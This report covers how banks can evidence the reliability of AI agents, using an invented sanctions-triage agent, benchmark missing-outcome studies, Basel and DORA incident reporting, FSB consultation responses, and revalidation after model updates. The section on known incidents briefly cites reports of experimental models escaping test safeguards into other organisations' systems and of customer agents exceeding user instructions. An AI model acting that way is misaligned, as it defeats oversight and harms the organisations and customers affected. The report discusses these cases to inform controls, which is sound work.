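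## What should a report on severe failures contain?

To use a claim that an agent's miss rate is below 1%, a bank's managers need to know what counted as a miss, how many matches the agent was given and what happened to the runs that crashed. A tail report puts these facts next to the rate. No regulator prescribes a format, so the example below is invented. It assumes that the bank has since confirmed alert 48213, the March dismissal, as a true match.

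### A half-page report for the triage agent

*Severe failure:* the agent dismisses a true sanctions match. The compliance committee set this limit on 2 February 2026, before testing began.

*Near miss:* the agent keeps a true match open despite making an error that could have led to a dismissal.

| | Test on known matches, October | Live use, March to November |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities for failure | 320 true matches | 45,000 alerts, with an unknown number of true matches |
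| Runs with no usable outcome | 8, after a server fault | 41, which all went to an analyst |
| Severe failures | 1 | At least 1 |
| Near misses | 5 | At least 2 |
| Observed miss rate | 1 in 312, or 0.3% | Unknown |
| 95% upper bound | 1.5%, or 4.9% if all 8 unknown runs were misses | 0.1% of dismissed alerts, from a random sample of 3,000 with no misses |
| Time to detection | Not applicable | 242 days |
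| Reversibility | Not applicable | Customer sent $1.4 million abroad; none recovered |

The worst live case was alert 48213, which the agent dismissed on 12 March after treating 03/07/1961 and 07/03/1961 as different dates of birth. The customer then made two payments abroad. An investigator found the error on 9 November, after a query from another bank.

*Worst test case, number 117:* The agent left the middle name out of its sanctions query, found no match and dismissed the alert.

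### Why each item is there

The date of the severity limit shows that the bank didn't choose the limit to fit the results. If the missed match in the October test involved a $500 transfer, a bank without a dated limit could decide afterwards that only transfers above $10,000 count, and report no failures.

A report should divide misses by the number of true matches, not the number of alerts. One known miss in 45,000 live alerts is about 0.002%. That looks far better than the test's 0.3% only because most of the live alerts contained no match to miss. The live count of misses is also a minimum, since nobody opens most dismissed alerts.

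Near misses are usually more common than failures, so they can reveal a fault earlier. Suppose the agent misread the date of birth in five matches but escalated them anyway because the passport numbers matched. The same misreading would be dangerous in a file without a passport number. Staff can find these cases only by reading the logs of runs that ended well. They also need a fixed definition of a near miss, or the count will depend on how strict the reader is.

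Time to detection affects how much damage a fault can do. At 60,000 alerts a year, the agent handled about 40,000 more alerts in the 242 days before anyone noticed the problem with dates. Average detection time includes only failures that someone found, so it can look short because the slowest cases are still undiscovered. Reversibility also affects the damage. If the bank had caught the error before the payments left, the same wrong decision would have done little harm.

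The bank should describe the worst cases one by one because there are too few for meaningful statistics, and they may need different fixes. Here, one failure came from a date format and the other from an incomplete query. The bank could model its report on accident investigations. In *9 seconds*, the blogger mhsu2112 drafts an "Agent Accident Report" about a coding agent that caused the company PocketOS to lose a database in April 2026. It imitates the US National Transportation Safety Board's reviews of plane crashes. AI models helped write it from public sources, so it is more useful as a format than as an account of what happened. A bank could work from its own logs and add which control should have stopped the error.

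### What missing outcomes can hide

The eight lost runs were only 2.5% of the October test, but counting them as misses more than triples the upper bound. A banking study in *DFAH-Bench* shows how such gaps arise and how to report them.

Khatchadourian had three versions of an AI assistant serve simulated bank customers, using 97 tasks and 698 bank documents. In all three, ordinary software checked whether a proposed change, such as a new email address, was properly formed and came with a policy. One version had only these structural checks. The other two also sent eligible changes to one of the AI judges described earlier, either the generative or the typed-choice judge.

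Of 1,080 scheduled runs, 1,033 had a known outcome. The other 47 had unknown outcomes for reasons such as malformed responses and communication failures. In the main part of the study, each version attempted 90 tasks three times.

| Version | Successes | Failures | Unknown | Possible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural checks only | 121 | 139 | 10 | 44.8% to 48.5% |
| With generative judge | 81 | 182 | 7 | 30.0% to 32.6% |
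| With typed-choice judge | 70 | 193 | 7 | 25.9% to 28.5% |

The last column comes from assigning the unknown outcomes both ways. If *s* is the number of successes, *u* the number of unknown outcomes and *N* the number of scheduled runs, then

lowest possible success rate = *s* / *N*

highest possible success rate = (*s* + *u*) / *N*

Each range runs from the rate if every unknown run failed to the rate if every one succeeded. The three ranges don't overlap, so the missing outcomes can't change the order of the versions.

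Missing outcomes matter more in a tail report because severe failures are so rare. Suppose a bank ran the same schedule and found no severe failures in the 1,033 runs with known outcomes. The 47 unknown runs could still all have been severe failures, so the rate on that schedule could be anywhere from 0% to 4.4%. The bank couldn't use this result to show that it had met a 1% limit.

These ranges account only for the missing runs, not for chance in the choice of tasks. On the 77 tasks with complete results for both judges, the typed-choice version's success rate was 3 percentage points lower (95% interval: 7.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher), so a new set of tasks might reverse the order of the two judges. The 4.9% in the triage report accounts for both missing runs and chance, because it is an upper bound calculated with the eight unknown runs counted as misses.

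Missing runs can also differ systematically from the rest. In a smaller part of the study, the assistant had to find the documents itself by keyword search. Of the 180 runs in that part, 21 had unknown outcomes, 18 of them because the request to the model exceeded a size limit. A bank that left out such runs would mostly be removing the cases with the most material to read.

#### Answers from a judge that never saw the case

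The generative judge gave a valid answer ("allow", "block" or "review") in 98.2% of its replies. But it replied in only some of the cases it was there to check:

- The assistant proposed 916 eligible changes.
- In 259 cases the input was too large, so the software never sent it to the judge.
- One further case produced no response.
- The judge returned 656 answers, of which 644 were valid.

The judge therefore covered 644 of 916 eligible changes, or 70.3%. The typed-choice judge had the same problem. Its answers were valid 99.5% of the time, but its coverage was 73.8%. The software also rejected three of its answers because their probabilities added up to 0.99 instead of 1.

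When a change was too large to check, the software withheld it and let the assistant try up to two more times. With the generative judge, 71 runs ended after a third refusal. In 67 of them, the judge had not seen any of the proposals, so counting these runs as dangerous actions that the judge stopped would be wrong in almost every case.

A bank that uses a second model to check the triage agent's dismissals should report coverage in the same way. Customers with long transaction histories produce the largest files, so a limit on file size could leave the dismissals for those customers unchecked.

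#### Completing a task is not the same as acting safely

The version with only structural checks completed the most tasks, but this doesn't make it the safest, because it had no judge to interrupt them. Versions with a judge could have completed fewer tasks because the judge stopped harmful changes, refused legitimate ones or never received the request. Khatchadourian had no independent assessment of whether each change was right, so the results don't show which explanation is right. Outsiders can't check either, because the banking data isn't public.

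A tail report should list severe failures separately from completed work, because an agent that finishes 95% of its cases may have finished some that it should have refused.

#### Giving every missing answer a fixed score

*Herculean* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests 30 combinations of agent software and model on trading, hedging, market reports and auditing. It handles missing answers differently, by keeping every step at which an agent submits nothing and giving that step a fixed result.

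| Task | How the benchmark treats a missing submission |
|---|---|
| Trading | As "hold", which here means no position that day |
| Hedging | As "hold", which keeps any open position |
| Market reports | Zero for quality and no investment position |
| Auditing | As a structural error, which counts as wrong |

A report should count missing or invalid submissions as failures, because excluding them inflates accuracy. On auditing tasks, one agent built on DeepSeek-V3.2 produced missing or invalid submissions in 59.2% of cases and was right in 15.9% of all cases. Excluding those submissions would have raised its accuracy to 39%.

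In trading, the rule may help an agent that fails to answer. All four stocks fell during the three-month test, by between 6.7% and 23.4%, so an agent that never submitted a decision would have returned zero and beaten buying and holding any of them. In a rising market, the same agent would have missed the gains.

A fixed score makes sense if it matches what the firm's system does when the agent gives no answer. In the triage example, the harness passed all 41 unusable live runs to an analyst, so the bank knows that none of them led to an automatic dismissal. It doesn't know what the agent decided in the eight lost test runs, so it should calculate the results twice, assuming the best outcome for those runs and then the worst. It should also report the number of missing runs of each kind separately, because an agent that often gives no answer creates work and delays even when the default is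 safe.

### What banks already record

Larger banks already use ten years of data on operational losses under the Basel rules, the international standards for bank capital. These losses come from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* sets the minimum loss for including an event at €20,000, which national supervisors may raise to €100,000.

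For each event, a bank records the date it happened (if known), the date the bank discovered it and the date the loss entered its accounts. It also records the loss before recoveries, any money recovered and the causes. A tail report can use the same fields. The gap between the first two dates is the time to detection, and the recoveries are the part of the loss that the bank reversed.

But the threshold applies to the bank's own losses. The $1.4 million in the March case was the customer's money, so the failure might not enter the data until a regulator fined the bank. The Basel Committee also excludes costs that an outsourcing company pays instead of the bank. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citi and Ally Bank have warned customers that they could be liable for mistakes by their own AI agents, though consumer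 protection law may still cover some of the resulting losses.

The Basel loss categories don't include AI agents either. A bank could file the March failure under "model / system misoperation" or under failure to investigate a client, so a later search might miss some of its agent failures. Climate-related losses can also fall into several categories, so the Basel Committee suggests in its guidance on climate risk that banks mark them with a flag. A bank could do the same for losses that involve an agent.

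#### Major incidents under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to report major technology incidents since January 2025. The thresholds are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024). An incident is major if it affects critical services and either involves malicious access that may cause data losses or meets at least two of these criteria:

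- *Scale:* it affects over 10% of the service's clients, over 100,000 clients or over 10% of daily transactions, among other tests.
- *Reputation:* it reaches the media, prompts repeated complaints, costs the firm important clients or is likely to stop it meeting regulatory requirements.
- *Duration:* it lasts over 24 hours or takes a critical service down for over two hours.
- *Geography:* it affects at least two EU countries.
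- *Data:* it harms data in a way that affects the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements.
- *Cost:* it costs the firm over €100,000.

The firm then reports in stages under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025). It must send the first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. An intermediate report follows within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of the latest intermediate one. The final report gives the root causes, costs and recoveries.

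The March failure might well meet two of the criteria, since it lasted far longer than 24 hours and could have put the bank in breach of sanctions law. It is less clear that it counts as an incident. DORA covers unplanned events that compromise "the security of the network and information systems", and an agent that misreads a date on a working system arguably hasn't compromised its security.

DORA's rule on recurring incidents suits agents particularly well. Firms must treat smaller incidents as one major incident if they happen at least twice in six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria. An agent can repeat one mistake across hundreds of files, with no single instance serious enough to report. The reporting deadlines are less helpful for time to detection because they depend on when the firm becomes aware of an incident. A bank that took 242 days to notice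 a failure could still report it on time.

| | Basel loss data | DORA reports | Tail report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers an entry | A loss of €20,000 or €100,000 | Impact on critical services plus the criteria above | A limit the firm set in advance |
| Failures that cost the firm nothing | No | If they meet the criteria | Yes |
| Near misses | No | Only voluntary notices of cyber threats | Yes |
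| Number of opportunities for failure | No | No | Yes |
| Dates of occurrence and discovery | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recoveries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Like the incident reports under the EU's AI Act, neither system records the number of opportunities, so neither gives a failure rate.

### Known incidents in financial firms

Good public evidence of severe failures by financial firms' own agents is scarce. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (November 2026) reported that, after experimental OpenAI models escaped their test safeguards and entered other organisations' systems, several banks set up teams to look for similar weaknesses and restricted what their agents could access. Reuters' unnamed sources knew of no bank affected by such an incident. Their statements don't cover ordinary mistakes, such as a wrongly dismissed alert, which would attract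 much less attention.

The clearest financial loss comes from outside the regulated sector. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), a crypto trading agent misread a social media user's request for a small donation and sent its entire holdings, and nobody could reverse the transfer. The case supports enforcing a fixed limit on the size of each payment outside the model, but a single event can't show how often such agents fail.

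Banks have also had trouble with their customers' agents. In October 2026, major US banks were blocking outside agents from customer accounts after some appeared to exceed their users' instructions, according to NDTV's *Top US Banks Block AI Agents As Bots Access Customer Accounts*. Morgan Stanley had seen no rogue agents on its own systems. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* adds that there were no confirmed reports of customers losing money.

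The small number of known cases could mean that severe failures are rare, that firms haven't noticed them or that firms keep them private. A bank that published the March case could face lawsuits and bad press, and it would tell criminals which kind of alert its agent gets wrong. Requiring firms to publish every tail report might also encourage them to define severe failures narrowly or look for them less carefully.

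#### Confidential and pooled reports

DORA offers a compromise in which firms report to their supervisor by name, supervisors share the details with one another, and the public sees anonymised totals. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counts 3,383 major incidents in the first year, or 0.18 per firm. Failures at outside companies caused almost a third of these incidents.

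Pooling results across banks would help most with rare failures. If ten banks each had 30 true matches a year, together they could collect as many clean results in one year as a single bank could in about ten years. But the pooled miss rate could differ from an individual bank's rate. If nine agents never missed a match and the tenth missed 10%, the pooled rate would be 1%. Banks would therefore have to report which model, harness and tools they used, and supervisors would have to check whether failures at different banks had a shared cause.

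The European totals also show how easily pooled figures can mislead. The European Supervisory Authorities left out about 15% of the year's reported incidents because they had not received final reports by 5 February 2026. Some of these incidents were recent, but those that take longest to resolve are also more likely to be missing. In one sector, one firm inflated the count by applying the criteria differently for much of the year.

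Totals also leave out the details that make individual cases useful. Supervisors could publish short anonymised accounts of the worst agent failures alongside the counts. If an account described a match missed because of a date format, for example, other banks could check their own formats without knowing which bank had missed it.

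## How much evidence is enough for which use?

An agent that drafts notes for an analyst can do less harm than one that closes alerts on its own, so few people would test both equally hard. People disagree about how much testing the safer agent needs and who decides which agent is safer. Much of this argument took place in responses to the Financial Stability Board's June 2026 draft. The FSB (2026) lists more than 100 respondents, including banks, trade bodies, vendors and individuals.

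### A common minimum for every agent

One position is that every agent involved in a decision should meet the same minimum standard, because a firm can't know that a use is harmless until it has some record of what the agent does. An agent's authority can also grow. A bank deciding next year whether to let its note-drafting agent close alerts will want this year's logs.

*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) proposes a demanding standard under which firms would keep everything they need to rerun a past decision, including the model's weights, the exact content of each tool call, the temperature and seed, the messages between agents and the policy limits in force.

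FINOS's *Response to Consultation* suggests a lighter baseline. Each agent would have its own digital identity and a fixed list of tools, a person would approve its work at set points, and the firm would protect the agent's memory from tampering and log its tool use. FINOS also told the FSB to ask for records of decisions and actions instead of the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what the model did. This advice seems inconsistent with FINOS's own logging tiers, which add written reasoning before they add tamper-evident storage.

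The main objection to a common minimum is that no single level of evidence suits every use. For example, a bank that rents its model can't store the weights, so *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* recommends that it delegate less or run a model on its own machines. That advice is reasonable when the model closes sanctions alerts but excessive when it tidies an analyst's notes. A minimum strict enough for closing alerts would rule out many harmless uses, but relaxing it to allow them would leave little evidence about how well the model closes alerts.

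Devin's *Response to the Financial Stability Board consultation* limits the evidence requirement to material decisions. For those, a firm should be able to show that it authorised its reliance on the AI, verified the output beforehand and can reconstruct the decision afterwards. To apply this standard, someone still has to determine which decisions are material.

### Evidence in proportion to the harm

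GFMA (2026), a trade body for large banks and other capital-market firms, told the FSB in July that low-risk and internal productivity uses should need less documentation, validation and senior attention than uses that affect customers. It said business teams could test low-risk uses themselves, without independent validators. UK Finance (2026), the British banking trade body, also supported a proportionate approach. The FSB's final text is similar and, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), also ties the intensity of human oversight to the AI's autonomy, complexity and explainability.

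GFMA considers approval before launch insufficient for agents and asks for monitoring in live use and auditable records of multi-step work, so it doesn't want less evidence everywhere. It also warns that too much emphasis on extreme scenarios could lead firms to neglect basic protections, though this warning is about cyber defence. Tail reporting could create the same problem if a bank spent months looking for a one-in-100,000 failure and skipped basic checks, such as whether dates are in the right format.

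The weak point is who assesses the risk. GFMA wants each firm to develop its own way of judging how important a use is. Better Markets' *Response to Consultation*, from a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, points out that firms have a commercial incentive to move fast. It warns that a voluntary menu may simply validate what they were already doing. Better Markets asked the FSB to present its practices as a floor and to invite national authorities to turn them into firmer expectations. It also wanted:

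- a named senior person accountable for each high-risk use, with no option to pass that responsibility to a vendor
- a strong presumption against full autonomy when an agent handles customers' money or makes legally significant decisions about consumers
- a new risk rating whenever an AI system does something outside its documented scope.

Better Markets agrees with GFMA that controls should scale with risk, but it objects to firms using their small size, or how much control they want, as a reason to do less. In the triage example, a project team could call the agent low-risk because it "only sorts alerts", even though GFMA's criteria, which include autonomy and the effect on customers, would point to a high rating. The bank could guard against this by having someone outside the project rate the risk before testing starts.

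### Limits on what the agent can do

Malka Sprung, founder of the software company GOLDAi, would rely less on studying an agent's behaviour and more on restricting its authority. GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation* summarises this as "models may propose; institutions determine". The agent can read files, make plans and request an action. A separate layer of software compares the request with the bank's policies, the agent's permissions and verified facts. It allows the action, blocks it, attaches a condition or refers it to a person. It also records the facts and the policy version used in each decision, so a reviewer can replay it.

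For the triage agent, this layer could run the simple checks on sanctions results and date formats suggested earlier, and require the customer's full name in the query. Together, these rules would have stopped both the March dismissal and the mistake in test case 117, without the bank needing to know how often the model makes either mistake. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, an automatic halt and hard loss limits stopped agents from deepening a crash, which also supports this approach.

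According to Hsu and colleagues, Singapore's central bank and its industry partners published a reference design in July 2026 that similarly checks an agent's identity, authority and risk limits before each action.

But rules catch only the mistakes somebody foresaw, and they can't check the agent's judgement of similar names. They also need reliable facts, and Sprung accepts that a model may supply some of them. Hsu and colleagues see the two approaches as parts of one mechanism, in which controls enforce the limits and test evidence lets outsiders examine them.

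Sprung discloses a commercial interest and a pending patent on parts of the design. Sprung claims no results comparing the design with other approaches, so it is unknown how much testing such rules could replace.

### Do firms ask as much of people?

Requiring replay may hold software to a standard that the people it replaces would fail. No bank asks an analyst to decide the same alert 20 times or keeps a complete record of everything the analyst read. At worst, a bank could reject an agent that misses 1% of sanctions matches and keep a human process that misses 3%. GFMA makes the related point that using AI in an existing process shouldn't automatically count as making the process riskier.

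An agent's mistakes can spread further than a human analyst's and are cheaper to look for. Thirty analysts are likely to make different mistakes, while one agent can misread dates in the same way across 60,000 alerts. The bank can also rerun an agent for a few cents. If testers reset the data, the agent's previous answer will not affect the new one, whereas an analyst would probably recognise a repeated alert.

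The comparison with people is still useful for choosing a pass mark. The bank can mix known matches into its analysts' ordinary work, count how many they miss, and require the agent to do at least as well. The pass mark would then be based on something other than the agent's own results.

### Three published schemes

Hsu and colleagues' Agent Reliability Profile is the fullest published scheme for a deployed financial agent. It places the agent in one of five autonomy tiers, from T0, where it only makes suggestions, to T4, where it acts without anyone's approval at the time. It also sorts actions into twelve classes, mainly by how hard they are to undo, from reading a file at one end to moving funds and creating other agents near the other.

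A profile can have one of three levels of assurance. At the lowest level, the firm compiles the profile from documents and settings without running the agent. At the middle level, the firm tests the agent in its own environment, and at the highest, an independent assessor runs those tests. The profile's overall level is the lowest it achieves for autonomy, operating context, actions or controls, so good evidence about one doesn't make up for weak evidence about another.

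Their worked example is an agent that triages alerts about suspicious payments. It drafts a narrative and recommends an outcome, but an analyst must approve every recommendation, and the agent may not close a case. A single invented fact in a draft is enough for the agent to fail the profile. The example excludes sanctions evasion, so even this profile wouldn't cover the bank's agent.

Xia and colleagues offer seven reporting items for research on trading agents: data, time order, the meaning of the agent's actions, trading costs, leaks of future information, code and logs, and interaction between agents. Which items apply depends on the task. For example, a study of a complete trading system has to report trading costs, because its profits mean little without them, but a study of a model that only rates the sentiment of news articles does not.

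The items on time order and leaks also apply to triage. If the bank tests its agent on March alerts, it should use the sanctions list and case notes as they stood in March, because a later note could reveal the answer.

A different problem is that the measure a firm relies on may itself mislead. *A Methodology for Assessing the Risk of Metric Failure in LLMs* (Flanagan, Das and colleagues, 2025) lists 13 ways this can happen and gives each one a probability, an impact and a remedy. Most of the team works at BNY, a large US bank.

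Two of the 13 are especially relevant to an evidence pack. Experts have time to check only a handful of outputs, so they may miss rare critical failures. The BNY team rates this high in probability and medium in impact, but that impact rating seems too low for sanctions work. Experts may also score an agent generously to speed up its approval, which the team rates medium in probability and high in impact. The team recommends hiding information that could bias reviewers and rotating the reviewers.

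| | Hsu and colleagues | Xia and colleagues | Flanagan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it assesses | One deployed agent | One study | The measure of performance |
| Logs | Every tool call | Structured decision logs | Changes to the measure and who owns it |
| Replay | Repeated runs, plus replay material if safe to share | Code, settings and random seeds | – |
| Perturbation tests | Equivalent inputs, bad data, tool faults, hostile text | – | Small changes that distort a score |
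| Severe failures | Pass-or-fail floors; frequency and severity of errors | – | Warning about small expert samples |
| Numerical pass marks | Firm sets them before testing | – | – |
| Test on live deployments | Not yet | None reported | None reported |

None of the three has evidence from a live deployment that following it prevents failures. Hsu and colleagues say their next step is to compile profiles for real agents, and they would reconsider if profiles proved too expensive or didn't help anyone make decisions. Xia and colleagues counted how many of 80 studies reported certain details. For example, 50 described how earlier data was separated from later test data. These counts don't show whether reporting such details leads to better agents. Flanagan and colleagues' ratings are the judgement of BNY experts, based on the bank's own uses.

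### An evidence pack at three levels of authority

The tables below set out a pack for the invented triage agent. All the numbers are illustrative. The three levels of authority correspond roughly to Hsu and colleagues' tiers T0, T2 and T3. Each column also includes the logs and types of test in the columns to its left.

| | Drafts notes | Recommends an outcome | Closes alerts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
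| Logs | Prompt, model version, all tool calls and results, final note | Analyst's decision, edits and time taken | Second record from outside the harness; tamper-evident storage |
| Recorded replay | Any disputed note | Any disputed recommendation | Any disputed closure, plus a partial replay of every known miss |
| Live reruns | 50 alerts, 5 times each | 200 alerts, 5 times each | 500 alerts, 10 times each |
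| Perturbation tests | 50 cases with missing data or tool faults | 200 cases, adding changed names, dates and layouts | 500 cases, adding past incidents, boundary cases and other agents' wrong decisions |
| Altered cases handled correctly in every run | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| Limits outside the model | No access to the tool that closes alerts | No access to the tool that closes alerts | Can close an alert only if it passes fixed rules |
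| Who runs the tests | Project team | The bank's validators | Independent assessor |

If the agent dismisses, or recommends dismissing, any altered case that contains a true match, the bank should treat this as a severe failure and investigate, even if the agent's overall score meets the pass mark for altered cases.

#### How tight the tail bound should be

What counts as a severe failure depends on the agent's authority. An agent that drafts notes fails severely if a note hides or misstates a true sanctions match. An agent that recommends outcomes fails severely if it recommends dismissing a true match, and one that closes alerts fails severely if it dismisses a true match.

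Suppose the bank wants to miss no more than 1% of true matches at every level. When an analyst reviews the agent's work, a match slips through only if the agent errs and the analyst fails to notice:

bound on missed matches = bound on the agent's errors × bound on the share of those errors that analysts miss

The bank can measure what share of errors the analysts catch by planting errors in the work they review. Hsu and colleagues recommend such tests, with safeguards so that no planted error takes effect and managers don't use the results to punish staff.

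| | Drafts notes | Recommends an outcome | Closes alerts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on the agent's errors | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| True matches the agent must handle without a severe failure | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| Bound on errors that analysts miss | 10% | 20% | No review |
| Planted errors that analysts must catch without a miss | 29 | 14 | – |
| Bound on missed matches | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The analysts' bound is tighter for notes because analysts still have to read the file and reach their own decision. Each bound in the table comes from a test with 95% confidence, so the product of two bounds holds with at least 90% confidence.

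The calculation also assumes that analysts catch real errors as often as planted ones. They may catch fewer real ones, because a match the agent gets wrong can be hard for a person too. The planted errors should therefore include mistakes the agent has made, such as the swapped dates.

A bank with 300 true matches a year could still miss three of them under a 1% limit. If that is unacceptable, the bank could set a 0.1% limit for an agent that closes alerts alone, but showing that the agent meets it would take 2,995 true matches without a miss. Few banks could find that many, so most would have to rely more on fixed rules or keep a person involved.

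The middle column applies only if analysts really review the recommendations. If the approval log shows that analysts accept them reflexively, Hsu and colleagues would move the agent up to T3, and the bank would need the evidence in the right-hand column.

Review may also weaken as people come to trust the agent. AI Standards Lab told the FSB about a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which people with more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically about its output. The survey doesn't establish that confidence caused this, but it is still a good reason to repeat the planted-error test after analysts have worked with the agent for some months.

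### What the tests would cost

Xia and colleagues give a simple formula for the yearly cost of running an agent:

yearly cost = working days × decisions per day × cost per decision

They advise firms to state the model version, the price date and the amount of text assumed in any cost estimate, because vendors change their prices often. This estimate assumes that one triage run reads 20,000 tokens and writes 1,500, at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. That comes to about 8 cents per run, or 10 cents with a margin for tool charges. Ordinary use would then cost 250 × 240 × $0.10, or $6,000 a year.

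For the tests, suppose the agent runs once on each true match. It runs three times on each altered case at the two lower levels of authority and five times at the highest. Staff need half an hour to prepare and check each true match, altered case or planted error, and their time costs $75 an hour. At the highest level, they also spend five minutes on each of 3,000 randomly chosen dismissals a year.

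| | Drafts notes | Recommends an outcome | Closes alerts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on true matches | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| Live reruns | 250 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Runs on altered cases | 150 | 600 | 2,500 |
| Total runs | 429 | 1,659 | 7,799 |
| Cost of the runs | $43 | $166 | $780 |
| Staff time | 54 hours | 137 hours | 650 hours |
| Cost of staff time | $4,000 | $10,000 | $49,000 |

Nearly all the cost is staff time. Even if each run cost ten times as much, the runs at the highest level would total $7,800, less than a sixth of the staff cost. A bank that wants to save money should therefore reuse well-prepared cases rather than cut the number of runs, as long as it hasn't adjusted the agent to those cases. The table leaves out the cost of building the logging system, the independent assessor's fee and any retests after a failure.

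For a bank with 60,000 alerts a year, even the most demanding evidence pack could save more time than it takes to produce. If analysts spend five minutes reviewing each recommendation, they spend 5,000 hours a year on reviews. Letting the agent close alerts alone would save a good part of that time and require 650 hours of testing.

### Small firms

A small bank needs as many true matches for a 1% bound as a large one. A bank with 2,000 alerts a year would spend about 400 hours preparing the cases for the highest level, even without the random sample, but could save at most 167 hours of review a year. If 0.5% of its alerts were true matches, it would see only ten a year and take about 30 years to collect the 299 it needs from its own alerts.

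Better Markets doesn't want rules that only large firms can afford, because they could push small banks out of the market. It also doesn't want small firms to run high-risk agents with weaker controls. A small bank can satisfy both concerns by giving its agent less authority instead of accepting less evidence. For example, the agent could draft notes and leave the decisions to analysts. This takes about 54 hours of preparation, and the bank gives up little because 2,000 alerts come to only eight a day.

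Even that level needs 29 true matches, or about three years' worth. Small banks could reach that number sooner by sharing anonymised cases. FINOS wants the FSB to recognise open libraries of controls, because when each firm writes its own controls, firms duplicate costs and produce evidence that can't be compared. FINOS publishes such libraries, so it has an interest in the proposal, but its argument is sound.

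Hsu and colleagues suggest going further with a shared benchmark, in which an independent assessor runs agents through the same hidden cases. They think this could help banks that lack the resources to evaluate agents themselves. But the benchmark would use its own test environment, so it wouldn't show that a particular bank's customer system writes dates differently from its sanctions list. Each bank would still need some perturbation tests on its own tools and data.

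Sharing tests also exposes banks to the same gaps in those tests. MSP Advisory's *Response to Consultation* warns of "correlated control failure", in which many institutions depend on the same means of checking their AI. If a common test set contained no swapped dates, every bank that relied on it could approve an agent with the same fault. Banks that pool their test cases should keep adding new ones from their own incidents.

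## When does the evidence stop being valid?

An evidence pack describes an agent as it was when the bank tested it, so the test results predict the agent's behaviour only while the agent and its work stay much the same. Suppose the triage agent passes its tests in October and starts closing alerts alone. By the following summer, the vendor may have retired the model, staff may have rewritten the instructions and the bank may have opened in another country. The October results may then no longer predict what the agent will do, though the March log is still good evidence of what it did that month.

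### What each change undermines

| What changes | Example | Results the bank can no longer rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor retires the version the bank tested | Live reruns, perturbation tests and the bound on severe failures |
| Prompt or harness | Staff replace version 9 of the instructions | The same three, plus checks on the log if the harness changed |
| Tools and permissions | The agent gains the power to close alerts | Tests that involve the tool, and the risk rating if the agent's authority grew |
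| Data | The profile system starts writing the month first | Perturbation tests on that data, and the bound on severe failures |
| Mix of cases | The bank takes on customers in a new country | Average accuracy and the bound on severe failures |

A change in the mix of cases is the easiest to overlook, because the agent itself stays the same. Suppose the agent misses 0.5% of true matches when the name was originally written in Latin letters and 5% when it was transliterated from another script. If transliterated names make up 10% of true matches, the overall miss rate is 0.95%, just within a 1% limit. If their share rises to 40%, the overall miss rate rises to 2.3%.

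An agent's authority can also change while its model and prompt stay the same. Mayer Brown advises banks to put any expansion of an agent's access or autonomy through change control, a formal process for approving changes. In the triage example, letting the agent close alerts instead of only recommending outcomes would require the stricter evidence pack, even if its answers stayed the same.

### Review on a fixed date or after a change

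Many firms review their models at set intervals. If the bank reviews its agent every January and the vendor updates the model in February, an untested version could handle 55,000 alerts before the next review. Steptoe reports that the OCC has questioned point-in-time validation for this reason.

In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Henry Han of Baylor University proposes event-driven reauthorisation. The firm would renew its permission for an agent whenever the vendor updates the model or changes the settings customers can control, or when the firm rearranges how its agents work together.

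In one experiment, Han gave 32 invented financial cases to four successive releases of Claude Opus, spread over 185 days. Each release handled each case three times with the same instructions. The second release's most common decision matched the first's on all 32 cases, but agreement with the first release then fell to 29. Every changed decision became more cautious, for example from "buy" to "hold", and the third and fourth releases changed different cases. Nobody graded the new decisions, so they may have been improvements.

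Another experiment compared a single agent with a chain of ten agents using the same small model. With the temperature at zero, each setup made the same decision every time it ran a given case, but the two setups agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases. A bank that splits one agent's work among several should retest the whole system, even if it keeps the same model.

Han also compared two versions of an ordinary credit-scoring model, the second trained on more data than the first. The two versions ranked borrowers by risk almost equally well, but 23 of 1,937 decisions changed. One score fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, crossing a threshold of 0.55, which changed the decision from "deny" to "refer". All 23 scores had started within 0.0161 of a threshold. After an update, a firm should therefore check cases near a threshold first. It also needs the old version to explain decisions made with it.

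These results support retesting after a change. They don't show that event-driven review finds more problems than annual review, because Han didn't compare the two. An event-driven rule would have required three reviews in those 185 days, and the first would have found no changed decisions. The 32 cases also can't show how often updates alter decisions in practice. All four Claude releases had separate names, so the experiment doesn't show that vendors silently change a model under the same name.

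A bank needs both kinds of review because a change in the model or tools gives it an obvious reason to retest, but a slow shift in customers or a decline in reviewers' attention may not. The size of the retest should match the size of the change. If correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions triggered 650 hours of work, staff would have a strong reason to leave such mistakes uncorrected.

### Telling a real change from noise

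After a change, a bank has to decide whether a different test result comes from the new version or from ordinary variation between runs. Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, using a research agent that answers questions about companies by searching their official filings. The agent came with a public benchmark and used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

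The benchmark's public set has 27 questions. Galeone and colleagues used 18 for development and set aside nine, about different companies, for the final test. Each question comes with criteria that a good answer must meet, such as a correct profit margin. Another language model graded the answers three times against each criterion.

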